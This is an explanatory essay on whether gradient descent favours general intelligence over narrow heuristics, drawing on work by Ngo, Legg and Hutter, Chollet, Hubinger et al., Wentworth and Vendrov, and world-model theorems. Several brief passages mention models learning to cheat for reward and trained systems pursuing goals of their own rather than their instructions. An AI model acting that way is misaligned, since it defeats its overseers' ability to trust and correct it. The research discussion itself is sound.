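# Does AI training favour general intelligence when narrow solutions are available?

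## What does it mean for training to favour general intelligence?

In discussions of AI, general intelligence means the ability to do well at many different kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. One argument holds that capable AI systems will tend to acquire it because training will select for abilities such as planning and learning, which help with almost any task. The counterargument is that training selects only for a good score on its own objective, and that a narrow solution (one that does well on the training tasks but is of little use outside them) may score as well or be found sooner. Richard Ngo (2020) named these two expectations in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*. The "easy paths hypothesis" is that many training environments lead readily to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the "hard paths hypothesis" is that few do.

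### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training it requires examples and a loss, which is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with more examples, often millions of times. The examples come from a training distribution, which is the range of cases the developers include and how often each kind appears.

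Suppose a small network receives two whole numbers between 0 and 99 and has to output their sum. Its training data contain 3,000 of the 10,000 possible pairs. The network could memorize those 3,000 answers as a table, or it could learn to add column by column, with carrying. Both solutions answer every training pair correctly, so they have the same training loss. The table has no answers for the other 7,000 pairs.

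Some solutions fall between memorising answers and real addition. A network might add each column but never carry, which gives the right answer for 34 + 52 (86) but the wrong one for 37 + 58 (85 instead of 95). This is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that works in a limited range of situations. It works for the 3,025 pairs, out of 10,000, in which neither column adds up to more than 9. If the training distribution contained only these pairs, the heuristic would have as low a loss as real addition. A circuit is a part of a trained network that carries out an identifiable computation, such as working out the carry. One network can contain many circuits, and it can combine some memorised answers with part of a rule.

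The same choice arises in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In pretraining, their first long stage of training, they learn to predict what comes next in a huge and varied body of text. This takes more than recall, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows with an example on its Alignment Science Blog: a text might contain the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. A model that was not trained on this product has to do some of the multiplication to continue the text correctly.

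Even so, a network that adds perfectly is far from generally intelligent, since it cannot even subtract. Moving from a rule for one task to competence across many tasks is a much larger step than moving from a memorised table to a rule. Ngo points out that the loss is always measured on a specific task, so developers have no principled way to reward a model for doing that task using methods that will carry over to very different ones.

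### Breadth and adaptability

People in this debate use "general" in two senses. One is breadth, meaning the number and variety of things a system can do. The other is adaptability, meaning how efficiently it learns to do something new. General capability includes both, but a system can have a lot of one and little of the other.

The best-known formal definition on the side of breadth comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who describe intelligence as the ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, so a board game or an exam can count as one. Their measure takes in every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that the total reward on offer has a fixed ceiling. It asks how much reward the agent would collect on average in each, and adds up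 the results, with simpler environments counting for more. In symbols:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ an environment, V the expected total reward, and K the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description counts for 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low on this measure because it can do nothing outside chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter place it below a very crude agent that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats it, because that agent gains a little in almost every environment. They also note that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until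 engineers reworked it. Nobody can compute the measure exactly, since no program can find K in general, and Legg and Hutter offer it as a definition, not a practical test.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence in terms of adaptability, as the efficiency with which a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill. The definition applies over a stated scope of tasks and takes into account how much those tasks differ from what the system has already met. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks neither has seen, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill alone because developers can produce as much skill as they like at any one task, given enough built-in knowledge or training data. A human who plays chess well must have learned the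 game, so the skill is evidence of a wider ability to learn, whereas a chess program's skill may be evidence only of its programmers' intelligence.

The two definitions are closer than they look, because Legg and Hutter's measure also rewards learning. The agent does not know in advance which environment it is in, so a quick learner collects more reward. Unlike Chollet's measure, though, theirs makes no deduction for answers that the makers built in beforehand. Chollet's formal scheme also separates the learner from what it produces. When an algorithm trains a network to play a game, the algorithm is the "intelligent system", and the finished network is a "skill program", a fixed record of what the algorithm has learned. In these terms, the strongest claim about training and general intelligence is that the skill program will itself become an efficient learner. Language models already do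 this to some extent through in-context learning, in which they pick up a task from examples in the input with no change to their parameters.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sorted the prominent definitions of AGI and found the same division, between AI that can do tasks and AI that can learn to do them. They prefer the second kind, partly because speed of adaptation gives researchers something definite to measure. Defining AGI by the tasks it can do requires an ever-growing list of tests. They also deny that even human intelligence is general.

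Many writers run together the two senses of general intelligence, breadth and adaptability. Ngo gave a reason in a 2022 interview with Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. He said that in a narrow domain, a system can memorise a set of heuristics or store all the information it needs in its parameters. This is harder when the system faces a wide range of environments, has little data to learn from, or must act coherently over weeks or months. Each of these conditions calls for a system that can do more with less information. If he is right, a system needs adaptability to become broad beyond a certain point.

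It is unclear how far off that point is, because a large enough store of narrow skills can look a lot like generality. Suppose one system has 1,000 separate skills, and learning one has no effect on any other. A second system has only 100 skills, but each extends to new domains slightly different from those it was trained on. On a fixed list of 1,000 tasks that matches the first system's skills, the first system would perform much better, and if that list were the training distribution, it would also have the lower loss. The second system is more valuable if a skill that has been extended to a neighbouring domain can then be extended to the domain beyond. If its skills extend only one step, the 1,000 separate skills may well be worth more.

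In either sense, generality is relative to some scope. *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence* (tailcalled, 2022) gives the example of a program that evaluates sums correctly, which would do terribly on a test that deducts a point for every correct sum. Averaged over all conceivable tasks, no method beats any other. General methods can exist because the tasks people actually face are a small, structured selection with many subtasks in common. Chollet likewise treats general intelligence as a matter of degree over a chosen scope.

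### When is a narrow solution available?

We can always describe a narrow solution to a set of training tasks, but it counts as available only if the training process can reach it and it scores about as well on the objective as a general solution would.

In the addition example, the rule that never carries is available as long as no training pair needs a carry. Once some do, the rule scores worse than real addition, and gradient descent can reduce the loss by moving away from it. The table is limited by its size. For numbers below 100 it needs at most 10,000 entries, which a modest network can hold. For numbers of up to ten digits there are 10^20 possible pairs, far more than any network has parameters, so a complete table is not available however well it would score. Capacity limits general solutions too, since a very small network may have room for a few memorised answers but not for the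 computation that carrying requires.

A solution can also score well, fit in the network, and still never appear, because gradient descent does not reach it. Ngo pictures training as movement over a landscape in which each location is a setting of the parameters and the height is the loss. Assuming a type of model that could implement general intelligence, he asks how much lower the general solutions lie than everything else, and whether the local slopes lead towards them or into hollows where the model has only narrow skills. The second question matters because gradient descent follows the slope from wherever the network is, whereas a perfect optimiser would find the lowest point whatever the slopes. Suppose the addition network has stored all 3,000 training answers. Its loss is close to zero, so the slope is nearly flat and further training barely moves the network towards addition. This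 changes if the loss includes something besides errors, such as a penalty on large parameters. Developers often add penalties of this kind, known as regularisation, to discourage memorising. Ngo expected them to help, but thought it unclear whether preventing memorisation would also produce the much broader generalisation from one task to another.

A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives a score and changes so as to score higher. A behaviour that the model never tries never receives a score. Mallen and Shlegeris observe in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that many current models probably finish this training without learning some kinds of cheating that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them. One pattern of behaviour may also win out over another because it improves its reward faster, an idea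 that *Physics of RL*, a post on toy models of reinforcement learning, calls "learnability". In his conversation with Filan, Ngo gave the example of dog breeding. Breeders' choices in some abstract sense reward any dog that would take over the world, yet centuries of breeding have not pushed dogs in that direction.

So both sides need a claim about what gradient descent finds. It is not enough to show that a generally intelligent system would have the lowest loss of all, or that some narrow solution would do equally well.

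### Three processes of selection

The word "select" needs some care too. The population geneticist George Price, in a manuscript from about 1971 that appeared after his death as *The Nature of Selection* (1995), looked for a definition that would cover genes, firms and trial-and-error learning alike. His example is a row of flasks that hold solutions of different strengths. Someone pours a little from each into a beaker. If the larger amounts come from the stronger solutions, the average concentration in the beakers is higher than it was in the flasks. Selection in relation to a property, for Price, is any process in which the amounts kept are non-randomly related to that property. When the items themselves do not change along the way, the shift in the average is

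Δx̄ = Cov(w, x) / w̄

where x is the property, w is how much of each item the process keeps, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when items with more of x also tend to have more of w.

The equation helps show what "training selects for generality" would mean. Let x be how general a solution is. If general solutions score better than the available narrow ones, the covariance is positive and generality increases. If they score the same, the covariance is zero and selection does not favour generality, even if generality might be useful later. Price adds that a property can increase without being the criterion for selection. A prospector who picks rocks for their visible gold will also collect silver if the two metals occur together. In training, low loss would be the gold and general capability the silver. A selection pressure, the tendency of a process to keep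 some traits over others because they score better on its criterion, may therefore act on general capability indirectly.

Price's picture fits gradient descent only loosely, because a training run adjusts a single network rather than selecting among a population of them. Mallen and Shlegeris provide a way to apply it to a single network, in which circuits compete for influence. One could measure a circuit's influence by removing the circuit and seeing how much the network's behaviour changes. In their example, a circuit makes a robot reach for trash whenever trash is near. If reaching for it brings reward, training strengthens the circuit. A circuit that helps in many situations has more chances to gain influence than one that helps in few, provided that its gains in one situation carry over to the others.

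Developers and users make a separate selection among finished systems. Developers test a model, change the training and try again, and they release only some of what they build. Users then choose what to pay for. Their criteria include price and reliability as well as skill. Goldfeder and colleagues expect models that cost too much, or are not accurate enough in the domains that matter, to lose out to better-matched ones. Natural selection, by contrast, keeps genes according to how well their carriers survive and reproduce, so a large brain has to help with these enough to make up for the energy it uses.

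An answer for one of these processes may not hold for another. Even if gradient descent produced a narrow model every time a company trained on a single business task, general systems could still take over the market if developers deliberately trained on very varied data and customers preferred buying one product to buying many. Conversely, general models could be easy to train, but buyers might still prefer small specialised ones because they are cheaper to run. Natural selection produced general intelligence in humans, but this does not show that gradient descent will produce it in a network that learns chess.

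All of this concerns what a system can do, not what goals it has. Mallen and Shlegeris developed their account to predict motivations, and argue that quite different motivations can earn the same reward in training. A system that could learn almost any task might follow its instructions faithfully or pursue a goal of its own.

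## Why might training favour general capability?

Gradient descent would favour general capability if general methods lowered the loss further, or more easily, than narrow ones. People who think they do usually give three reasons. First, some problems, such as finding a route or dividing up a budget, come up in pursuit of almost any goal. Second, training is biased towards compact solutions, and when tasks are varied, a few general parts take up less room than many special ones. Third, a planner has to solve small planning problems on the way to solving large ones, so it helps if the planner can accept any goal.

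### Problems that come up under almost any goal

Writers on AI use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that some things are useful as means to nearly any end. A bakery, a hospital and an army have different aims, but all need money, information and a way to schedule deliveries. The writer tailcalled extends the idea from resources to methods of thinking. Multiplying large matrices is convergent, like money, because it is useful for many tasks. An algorithm that classifies images in general can be used repeatedly, unlike one that can classify only a single image, which is useful at most once.

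Many heuristics are general in this way too. A driver travelling between any two cities usually does well to choose roads that reduce the straight-line distance to the destination. This heuristic depends on the road network and hardly at all on the goal, because the constraints (where the roads run, how fast cars can go) stay the same when the destination changes. A system that learned it for one destination could therefore use it for the others.

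None of this requires intelligence to have a simple core. No real system can calculate the expected value of every possible plan and choose the best, as an ideal agent would. Workable methods break the task into smaller problems and exploit many details of how the world happens to be. tailcalled therefore allows that general intelligence may consist of a huge number of accumulated tricks, each commonly useful.

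One commenter on the essay, Logan Zoellner, thinks that generality comes from simplicity instead. Playing Go and factoring large numbers have no subgoals in common, he argues, yet an algorithm that favours simple hypotheses would do better at both than one that does not. tailcalled answers that people use different methods for Go and for factoring, and that a program could recognise which problem it faced and run the matching method. This seems right, but it means that shared subproblems favour generality only as far as the training tasks overlap, since a bundle of narrow solutions works well for tasks with little in common. Training also favours a broadly useful skill only if the skill lowers the training loss. Knowing how to earn money, for example, helps with most goals but does not help a network to label X-rays.

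### Why compact solutions might be general

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when a trained network will itself contain an optimiser, meaning a process that searches through possible plans or actions for one that scores well on some internal standard. In one of their examples, a network has to output the path through a single long maze. It could store every turn, which takes 5,000 bits if the path has 5,000 two-way junctions. A program that finds a path through any maze might take only 2,000 bits (both figures are invented). If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it could therefore produce a solver for all mazes from training on just one.

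The pressure towards general capability would usually come from variety in the training tasks. Chess has an enormous number of positions, but looking ahead with the help of heuristics works in all of them, and storing that method takes far less room than storing a good move for each position. The tasks must share some structure, however. Hubinger and colleagues note that a classifier trained on random noise would be unlikely to benefit from compression.

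A common explanation for why gradient descent would favour short descriptions is that compact solutions occupy more of the space of possible networks. In a network with 100 parameters, each either on or off, a solution that needs specific values for 20 of them leaves the other 80 free, so 2^80 different networks implement it. If another solution needs specific values for 60, only 2^40 networks implement it. The compact solution is then about a trillion times more common, so a process that starts from a random network is much more likely to find it.

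Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured a bias of this kind in a very small setting, using functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so there are 2^128 such functions. The researchers set the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times, recorded which function it computed, and estimated each function's complexity from how well its list of 128 answers could be compressed. The chance of getting a particular function fell exponentially as its complexity rose. But the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, and in the network with the strongest bias the two effects roughly cancelled out.

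They then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. There are 2^64 functions that fit the training half perfectly, and picking one at random would do no better than chance on the test half. The network with the strong bias did far better than chance on simple target functions. Weakening the bias, by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range, made performance on simple targets significantly worse. Both networks did poorly on very complex targets. This is good evidence that networks can be biased towards simple functions without an added penalty for complexity, and that the bias helps when there is a simple rule to find.

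### How many tasks does it take?

Hubinger and colleagues also have an argument that relies on variety alone. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration, so that ten bits pick out one policy in 1,024. Training has a fixed budget of P bits. The environment contains N kinds of instance, and each kind needs a completely different policy. Some of the budget can go on tuning the network for particular kinds of instance. The rest can go on building an optimiser inside the network, which then applies x bits of its own to every instance it meets. Building this optimiser costs f(x) bits. Whatever is left has to be shared among the N kinds, whereas the network's own optimisation goes entirely into the instance at hand. The best choice of x is

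x* = argmax_x [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

subject to f(x) being no more than P. Until that limit is reached, it is worth adding another bit of internal optimisation as long as building it costs fewer than N bits of training. Suppose, purely for illustration, that P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². The results are:

| Kinds of instance (N) | Best x | Tuning per kind | Total per instance | Total with no internal optimiser |
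|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 499.5 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 40 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 25 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |

With two kinds of instance, an internal optimiser is hardly worth having. With a hundred, it should get the whole budget.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and some of its assumptions matter a lot. It assumes that the effort needed to build an optimiser doesn't depend on N, on the grounds that optimisation is much the same process in any environment. It also assumes that tuning for one kind of instance does nothing for the others. That fits poorly with the idea that most tasks share subproblems, since a heuristic that works on many kinds of instance would make tuning more effective than the formula allows. The computing power available when the network runs also limits x. In 2019 developers used vastly more computation to train most models than to run them, and Hubinger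 and colleagues thought this generally favoured doing the optimisation during training and ending up with a network of well-tuned heuristics.

A simpler calculation gives a break-even point. Suppose that a general core costs G to learn, that adapting it to each task costs a further g, and that a separate narrow solution costs c per task. For N tasks the general approach costs G + gN and the narrow approach costs cN, so the general one is cheaper when

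N > G / (c − g)

With G = 1,000, g = 10 and c = 50, which are again made-up numbers, the threshold is 1,000/40, or 25 tasks. If c is only 20, the threshold rises to 100. If c is 10 or less, the general core is never more economical, however many tasks there are. So two people can agree that general methods are more economical in the long run and still disagree about a particular training run, because they disagree about how much each narrow solution requires.

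However, training may not reach the general core even when it requires fewer resources overall. Hubinger and colleagues point out that much of an optimiser might have to be in place before it improved performance at all, so it could be hard to reach even when N is far above the threshold.

Training data that includes people might favour general capability. Predicting what someone will do often means working out how they would pursue their goals, and a network that can reason about other people's planning may be able to use the same machinery to make its own plans. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues expect tasks that involve modelling humans to be more likely to produce optimisers. To avoid unwanted optimisers, they suggest training many separate systems on restricted tasks.

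### A search that accepts any goal

In an exchange under Vendrov's post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth defines general-purpose search broadly, as a process that takes in any problem from a wide class and returns a plan that solves it. Trying every possible plan would meet this definition but would be far too slow for most real problems. People planning a journey instead settle one or two important points first, such as the day of travel, and fill in the details later.

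Efficient search needs heuristics, and a system that had to learn new ones for every problem would not be very general. A system can avoid this by using problem relaxation, which produces heuristics automatically. It drops some of the problem's constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the answer to guide its search for a solution to the original.

In a maze, for instance, the walls are the hard constraint. Without them, the shortest way to the exit is a straight line, whose length is easy to calculate. Walls can only make the route longer, so this estimate is never too high. Suppose a search has followed one passage for 6 metres and reached a point 10 metres from the exit in a straight line. It has followed another for 8 metres and reached a point 5 metres from the exit. Any route that continues from the first point must be at least 16 metres long, and any route from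 the second at least 13, so the second is the better one to explore next. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, uses estimates like these to find the shortest path without exploring every route.

The same procedure works for problems unrelated to mazes. Someone fitting a shopping trip into a busy week could ignore everything except their free time, find a slot, and only then consider which shop is nearest. Because relaxation can supply a heuristic for a problem that is new to the system, general search need not be slow.

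Search also tends to involve smaller searches. To plan a trip from Lisbon to Warsaw, a system might look for a route from Lisbon to Paris and another from Paris to Warsaw. A planner with the built-in goal "reach Warsaw" could not plan the first leg. A planner that takes the destination as an input can plan both legs and all the smaller stages within them, so the network has to store it only once. Wentworth therefore thinks a bias towards compactness will favour a search process that can accept new goals.

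The argument is stronger for networks that can reuse a circuit. A recurrent network applies the same parameters at every step, so it can run one search circuit many times. In a network that passes its input once through a fixed series of layers, a circuit in an early layer cannot run again on a result from a later one. The network would need a second copy of the circuit further along, which would use up the space that the general circuit was supposed to save. Language models are somewhere in between. Each pass goes through a fixed number of layers, but the model can output an intermediate result and then run the same parameters again with that result in its input.

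A search can accept many goals and still be narrow. For example, a planner that can find a route between any two cities accepts millions of different goals but cannot write a letter. Recursion is a reason to expect training to produce a search that covers the subproblems in the training tasks, but that search would be generally intelligent only if those subproblems were very varied.

### What must a capable agent know?

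An agent that pursues many goals in one environment might need to learn how that environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this in *General agents contain world models*. They use "world model" to mean an estimate of the probability that taking a given action in a given state will lead to each possible next state.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see which state it is in, every state can be reached from every other, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another never changes. The agent's goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might either carry out a series of repairs in the right order or go and find an engineer. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent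 could have, where δ is its failure rate.

Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can then recover the environment's transition probabilities just by setting the agent different goals and watching what it does. If P is the true probability of some transition, the error in the estimate is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 when n is 51 and about 0.011 when n is 5,001. An agent that can pursue longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model, even if it fails fairly often.

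The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose pressing a button sometimes opens a door, and the agent will press it 100 times. It achieves its goal if it moves left and the door then opens at most k times, or if it moves right and the door then opens more than k times. A competent agent picks whichever is more likely. The observer repeats the test with different values of k. If the agent moves right when k is 25 and left when k is 35, the door probably opens on about 30% of presses.

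The result does not apply to agents whose goals concern only the very next state. Such an agent's choices show which action is most likely to succeed, but it would choose the same action whether that action worked 95% of the time or only 5%, as long as the others were worse. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even partial information about the transition probabilities from this agent's behaviour. So world models become necessary only when goals extend over several steps.

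They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's conditions. The recovered model's average error was still low, and it shrank at about the rate in the formula as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

This could explain how training on a limited set of tasks leads to much wider ability. The proof only requires the agent to be good at a small set of simple goals, like the bets above. An agent that has learned to achieve those must have enough information about the environment to achieve any other goal in it, at least in principle. Richens and colleagues suggest that something similar may explain the unexpected abilities of large models.

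An agent can contain the information in a world model without being able to use it, though. The theorem applies to any agent that behaves well enough, whatever is going on inside. It would apply to an enormous table that listed the right move for every history and goal. An observer could work out a world model from the table, but the table could not use that model to plan for a goal it did not list. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that agents use their models for planning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) is consistent with this, since it counts even a policy, a rule for choosing actions, as something that can implicitly contain a model of the world.

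*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot fully see their environment. It also shows that the goals can be simpler, with only two alternatives in each. Oddly, the agent's first move reveals the transition probabilities even if all states look alike to it. After that move, it can do as well as possible by wandering at random, because there is no time limit and it will eventually try the action in question often enough. It only has to understand which of the two alternatives is more likely. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if delay were penalised.

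Other theorems show more clearly how an agent's knowledge depends on its tasks. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent does well on average over a set of prediction tasks, and proves that it must internally distinguish situations in which those tasks call for different confident predictions. The agent doesn't have to represent a distinction that no task tests. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that are not told which of several environments they are in. For example, a robot might work in two warehouses that look the same from the main junction, but the left aisle is blocked in one and the right aisle in the other. To do nearly as well as possible in both, the robot must reach the junction remembering something that distinguishes them. If the middle aisle were a good route in both warehouses, the robot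 could take it every time without needing that memory.

These results support a conditional form of the argument. If training requires an agent to succeed at many long-term goals, in environments it has to identify for itself, the agent must acquire broad knowledge and some ability to adapt. The results do not establish whether gradient descent will find such an agent, and training with narrower requirements can produce one that knows much less.

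### Is search worth the computation?

A very short program can take a very long time to run. Vendrov gives the example of bogosort, a joke method that sorts a list by shuffling it at random until the items happen to be in order. It may be the shortest possible sorting program. But a list of 10 different items has about 3.6 million possible orders, and a list of 20 has more than 2 × 10^18, so bogosort is useless for all but the shortest lists.

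Vendrov thinks the compression argument overlooks the limit on a network's computation. Human programmers often write short programs because their time is worth more than the computer's. Gradient descent instead looks for the parameters that give the best results in a network of fixed size, which in his example might perform 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications each. If the network uses part of this computation to generate and compare plans, it has less left for everything else. It may do better with a large collection of heuristics that go straight from the situation to a good action. Such a collection would take longer to describe, but gradient descent does little, if anything, to minimise description length.

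Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on running time to disfavour internal optimisers and a penalty on description length to favour them. On this view, whether ordinary training favours such optimisers depends on which penalty it resembles more. Ordinary training does not minimise description length directly. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how to do so by adding the length of the network's encoding to the usual measure of how well it fits the data. However, Urdshals (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, links a network's compressibility to the volume of the low-loss region around it, which gives some theoretical support to the idea that compact solutions occupy more of parameter space.

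But the argument for search requires a different kind of compactness. Compressing a network's parameters doesn't change its number of layers, whereas bogosort is short only because it can run for an unlimited time. Likewise, Mingard and colleagues measured how simple a network's answers were, not how much computation went into them. Neither finding therefore refutes Vendrov's objection.

In the comments on Vendrov's post, Wentworth replies that Vendrov's idea of search is too narrow. Listing possible actions and evaluating each one is the least efficient way to search. Good methods store the answers to common problems, use heuristics to decide where to look, and find new heuristics by relaxing constraints. These techniques are themselves general. Human problem-solvers spend most of their time on subproblems and analogies, and rather little comparing complete solutions.

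Vendrov agrees with this description of human thinking but would not call it search. He points out that Wentworth's definition might include even the standard procedure for solving a set of linear equations, which calculates the answer directly without considering alternatives. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "search" means. Wentworth's definition is more relevant to general intelligence, because what matters is whether a network can take in a new problem and solve it, however it does so. A method that solves any set of linear equations is general within its domain even though it doesn't compare alternatives. After reading Wentworth's case for general-purpose heuristics, Vendrov came to think algorithms like A* were considerably more likely, but he maintained that the compression argument was wrong.

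At the time, neither side had much evidence from trained networks. Hubinger said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that he had no idea how often trained networks contained optimisers, but guessed that most did not. He thought OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, was probably a "grab bag of heuristics" with little search. If so, a network can become very good at a complicated game without a general planner.

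From the start, though, Vendrov made an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit. If an agent faces a new random maze each time, it cannot memorise the path, and no simple rule about which way to turn will be reliable. Heuristics then save little or no computation compared with search, and even a slight bias towards simplicity could make the network learn to search. The amount of computation is not always fixed either. Hubinger and colleagues expected internal optimisers to be more likely to develop in networks that can save intermediate results and return to them, because these networks have more time to finish a calculation. A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can do this, so Vendrov's limit of 50 steps in a row applies to each word it produces, not the whole answer.

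## Why might narrow solutions win instead?

Training might never find general solutions, even if they would outscore narrow ones in a great many environments. Ngo bases his argument in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* on this possibility. The hard paths hypothesis is right if general solutions usually have little advantage in loss, or if gradient descent usually follows slopes that lead to other solutions.

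Gradient descent can lead to narrow solutions even when a general one has the lowest loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent starts with a loss of 2.0. It could learn 20 separate heuristics, each of which lowers the loss by 0.07, and end up at 0.6. A general planner would bring the loss down to 0.4, but it has several parts, and none of them helps until the others are in place. Gradient descent will learn the heuristics, because each one lowers the loss immediately. After that, the planner would lower the loss by only 0.2, compared with 1.6 at the start, so there is much less pressure to learn it.

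Whether an environment has easy paths also depends on the type of model and the training algorithm. Ngo assumes methods fairly similar to today's, with few built-in assumptions about what the model should learn, so that the environment mostly determines the result. He follows the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that methods making good use of growing computing power tend to beat those relying on human knowledge of the subject.

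Networks are very good at learning exactly what the feedback rewards, and large ones can memorise even random feedback. Since the loss covers only specific tasks, a general method's ability to do unfamiliar tasks as well does not lower the loss. Ngo accepts that training on many tasks may help, but he doubts developers could ever include close to the full variety of tasks they would want a general system to handle.

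### Chess, Go and StarCraft

Researchers have repeatedly expected a task to require general intelligence and then found it did not. In 1973 Allen Newell, a psychologist and pioneer of AI, wrote that chess involves planning, evaluation, reasoning about means and ends, and several kinds of learning. Many of his contemporaries thought a machine would need the whole range of rational thought to play well. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by searching through possible moves. According to Chollet, neither the chess program nor what researchers learned by building it was useful beyond similar board games. He thinks researchers erred by reasoning from how people play, since a machine can play chess without the abilities people bring to it.

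DeepMind's Go and StarCraft systems also beat leading players, and neither could do anything else. In 2019 Chollet knew of no use outside board games for AlphaGo, the Go program, or its successor AlphaZero. OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system that Hubinger suspected was a collection of heuristics, was not even general within its own game. After the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice, it could beat top players, but only in a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

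AlphaZero's training method was more general than the networks it produced. DeepMind used the method to train separate networks for chess, shogi and Go, each of which could play only its own game, and later adapted it to search for faster ways of multiplying matrices.

These cases are good evidence that a single task can be difficult and seem rich without requiring general intelligence. They are much weaker evidence about training on thousands of different tasks, because none of these systems were trained that way. In a 2014 forum post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong argued more broadly that AI researchers had been thinking about general intelligence since the 1950s and nearly all their successes had been narrow, so anyone who began with a high estimate of its feasibility should have lowered it. That inference was reasonable in 2014, but it is much less so now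 that a single language model can write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation.

### Are environments really the bottleneck?

If easy paths are rare, developers will have to design environments that contain them. Ngo mentions some suggested features, such as other agents whose growing skill keeps making the task harder, realistic simulations, and particular kinds of human feedback. Each could be difficult to provide. A model meant to invent scientific theories might need thousands or millions of example theories before it learned to reason scientifically instead of repeating what it had read. An agent meant to learn general tool use needs a world in which it can use objects flexibly, and Ngo thought even the best video games of 2020 were far from offering one. He also warns that earlier researchers wrongly believed they had found the right tasks. He does not think human evolution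 settles the matter, because only a species that had become intelligent could ask how easily intelligence arises.

The writer Gwern Branwen objected in the comments that a shortage of environments was not holding AI back. Nobody had failed at Go because they lacked a good simulator. Reinforcement learning still struggled with some of the 57 Atari games in the standard test set, so adding hundreds more would not have helped. GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI had just released, was trained on less than one full pass through its text. Gwern thought few researchers would say their main problem was having run out of unsolved tasks.

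Ngo replied that slow progress on existing environments is little evidence of what better ones could do. A better environment might be, for example, GPT-3's training text with the passages that contain good reasoning carefully marked. He also imagined researchers suddenly having 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future. If they still would not know what to train on to get much closer to AGI, he argued, then environments will become a bottleneck at some point. He conceded that the case that environments are already a bottleneck was much weaker, and said that his essay was mainly about the coming decades.

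So the two were largely talking about different periods. Developers have since put a lot of work into building environments and paying experts to write out their reasoning, as one would expect on Ngo's view. It is less clear that this work speeds up progress. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly dismissed the argument that better reinforcement learning environments would push progress above its existing trend.

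Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thought GPT-3 could not reason because its architecture was unsuited to reasoning, and that a model with a better architecture might become an AGI if trained on the same text. GPT-3 had picked up many human-like concepts just from predicting text, which suggested to him that its training environment was already rich enough. He also pointed out that an AI can learn from existing human language, whereas evolution had to produce speakers and listeners together. Ngo agreed with this last point and edited his essay to reflect it.

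They continued to disagree on the main point. Ngo argued that if GPT-3 could predict text so well without, arguably, being able to reason, then text prediction might not require reasoning, just as Deep Blue had shown that chess did not. He called GPT-3 the same type of evidence, although significantly weaker. He expected more powerful architectures, but not ones biased specifically towards reasoning. If later models learn to reason from much the same text, that would show that the environment was adequate all along. GPT-3's breadth had already moved Ngo some way in 2020 towards thinking that the environment mattered less than he had supposed.

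### How to buy skill

Chollet complains that developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or data, neither of which has to make the system any better at handling something new. This explains more precisely what went wrong with chess. Deep Blue is close to one extreme, because engineers built in nearly all its skill. Chollet's example of the other extreme is a lookup table that finds the stored situation nearest to each new one and returns the action that goes with it. The table generalises a little, because it can handle situations slightly different from those it has seen. More data will not extend how far it generalises, because the rule for measuring nearness fixes that, but with enough data the table could still master any video game.

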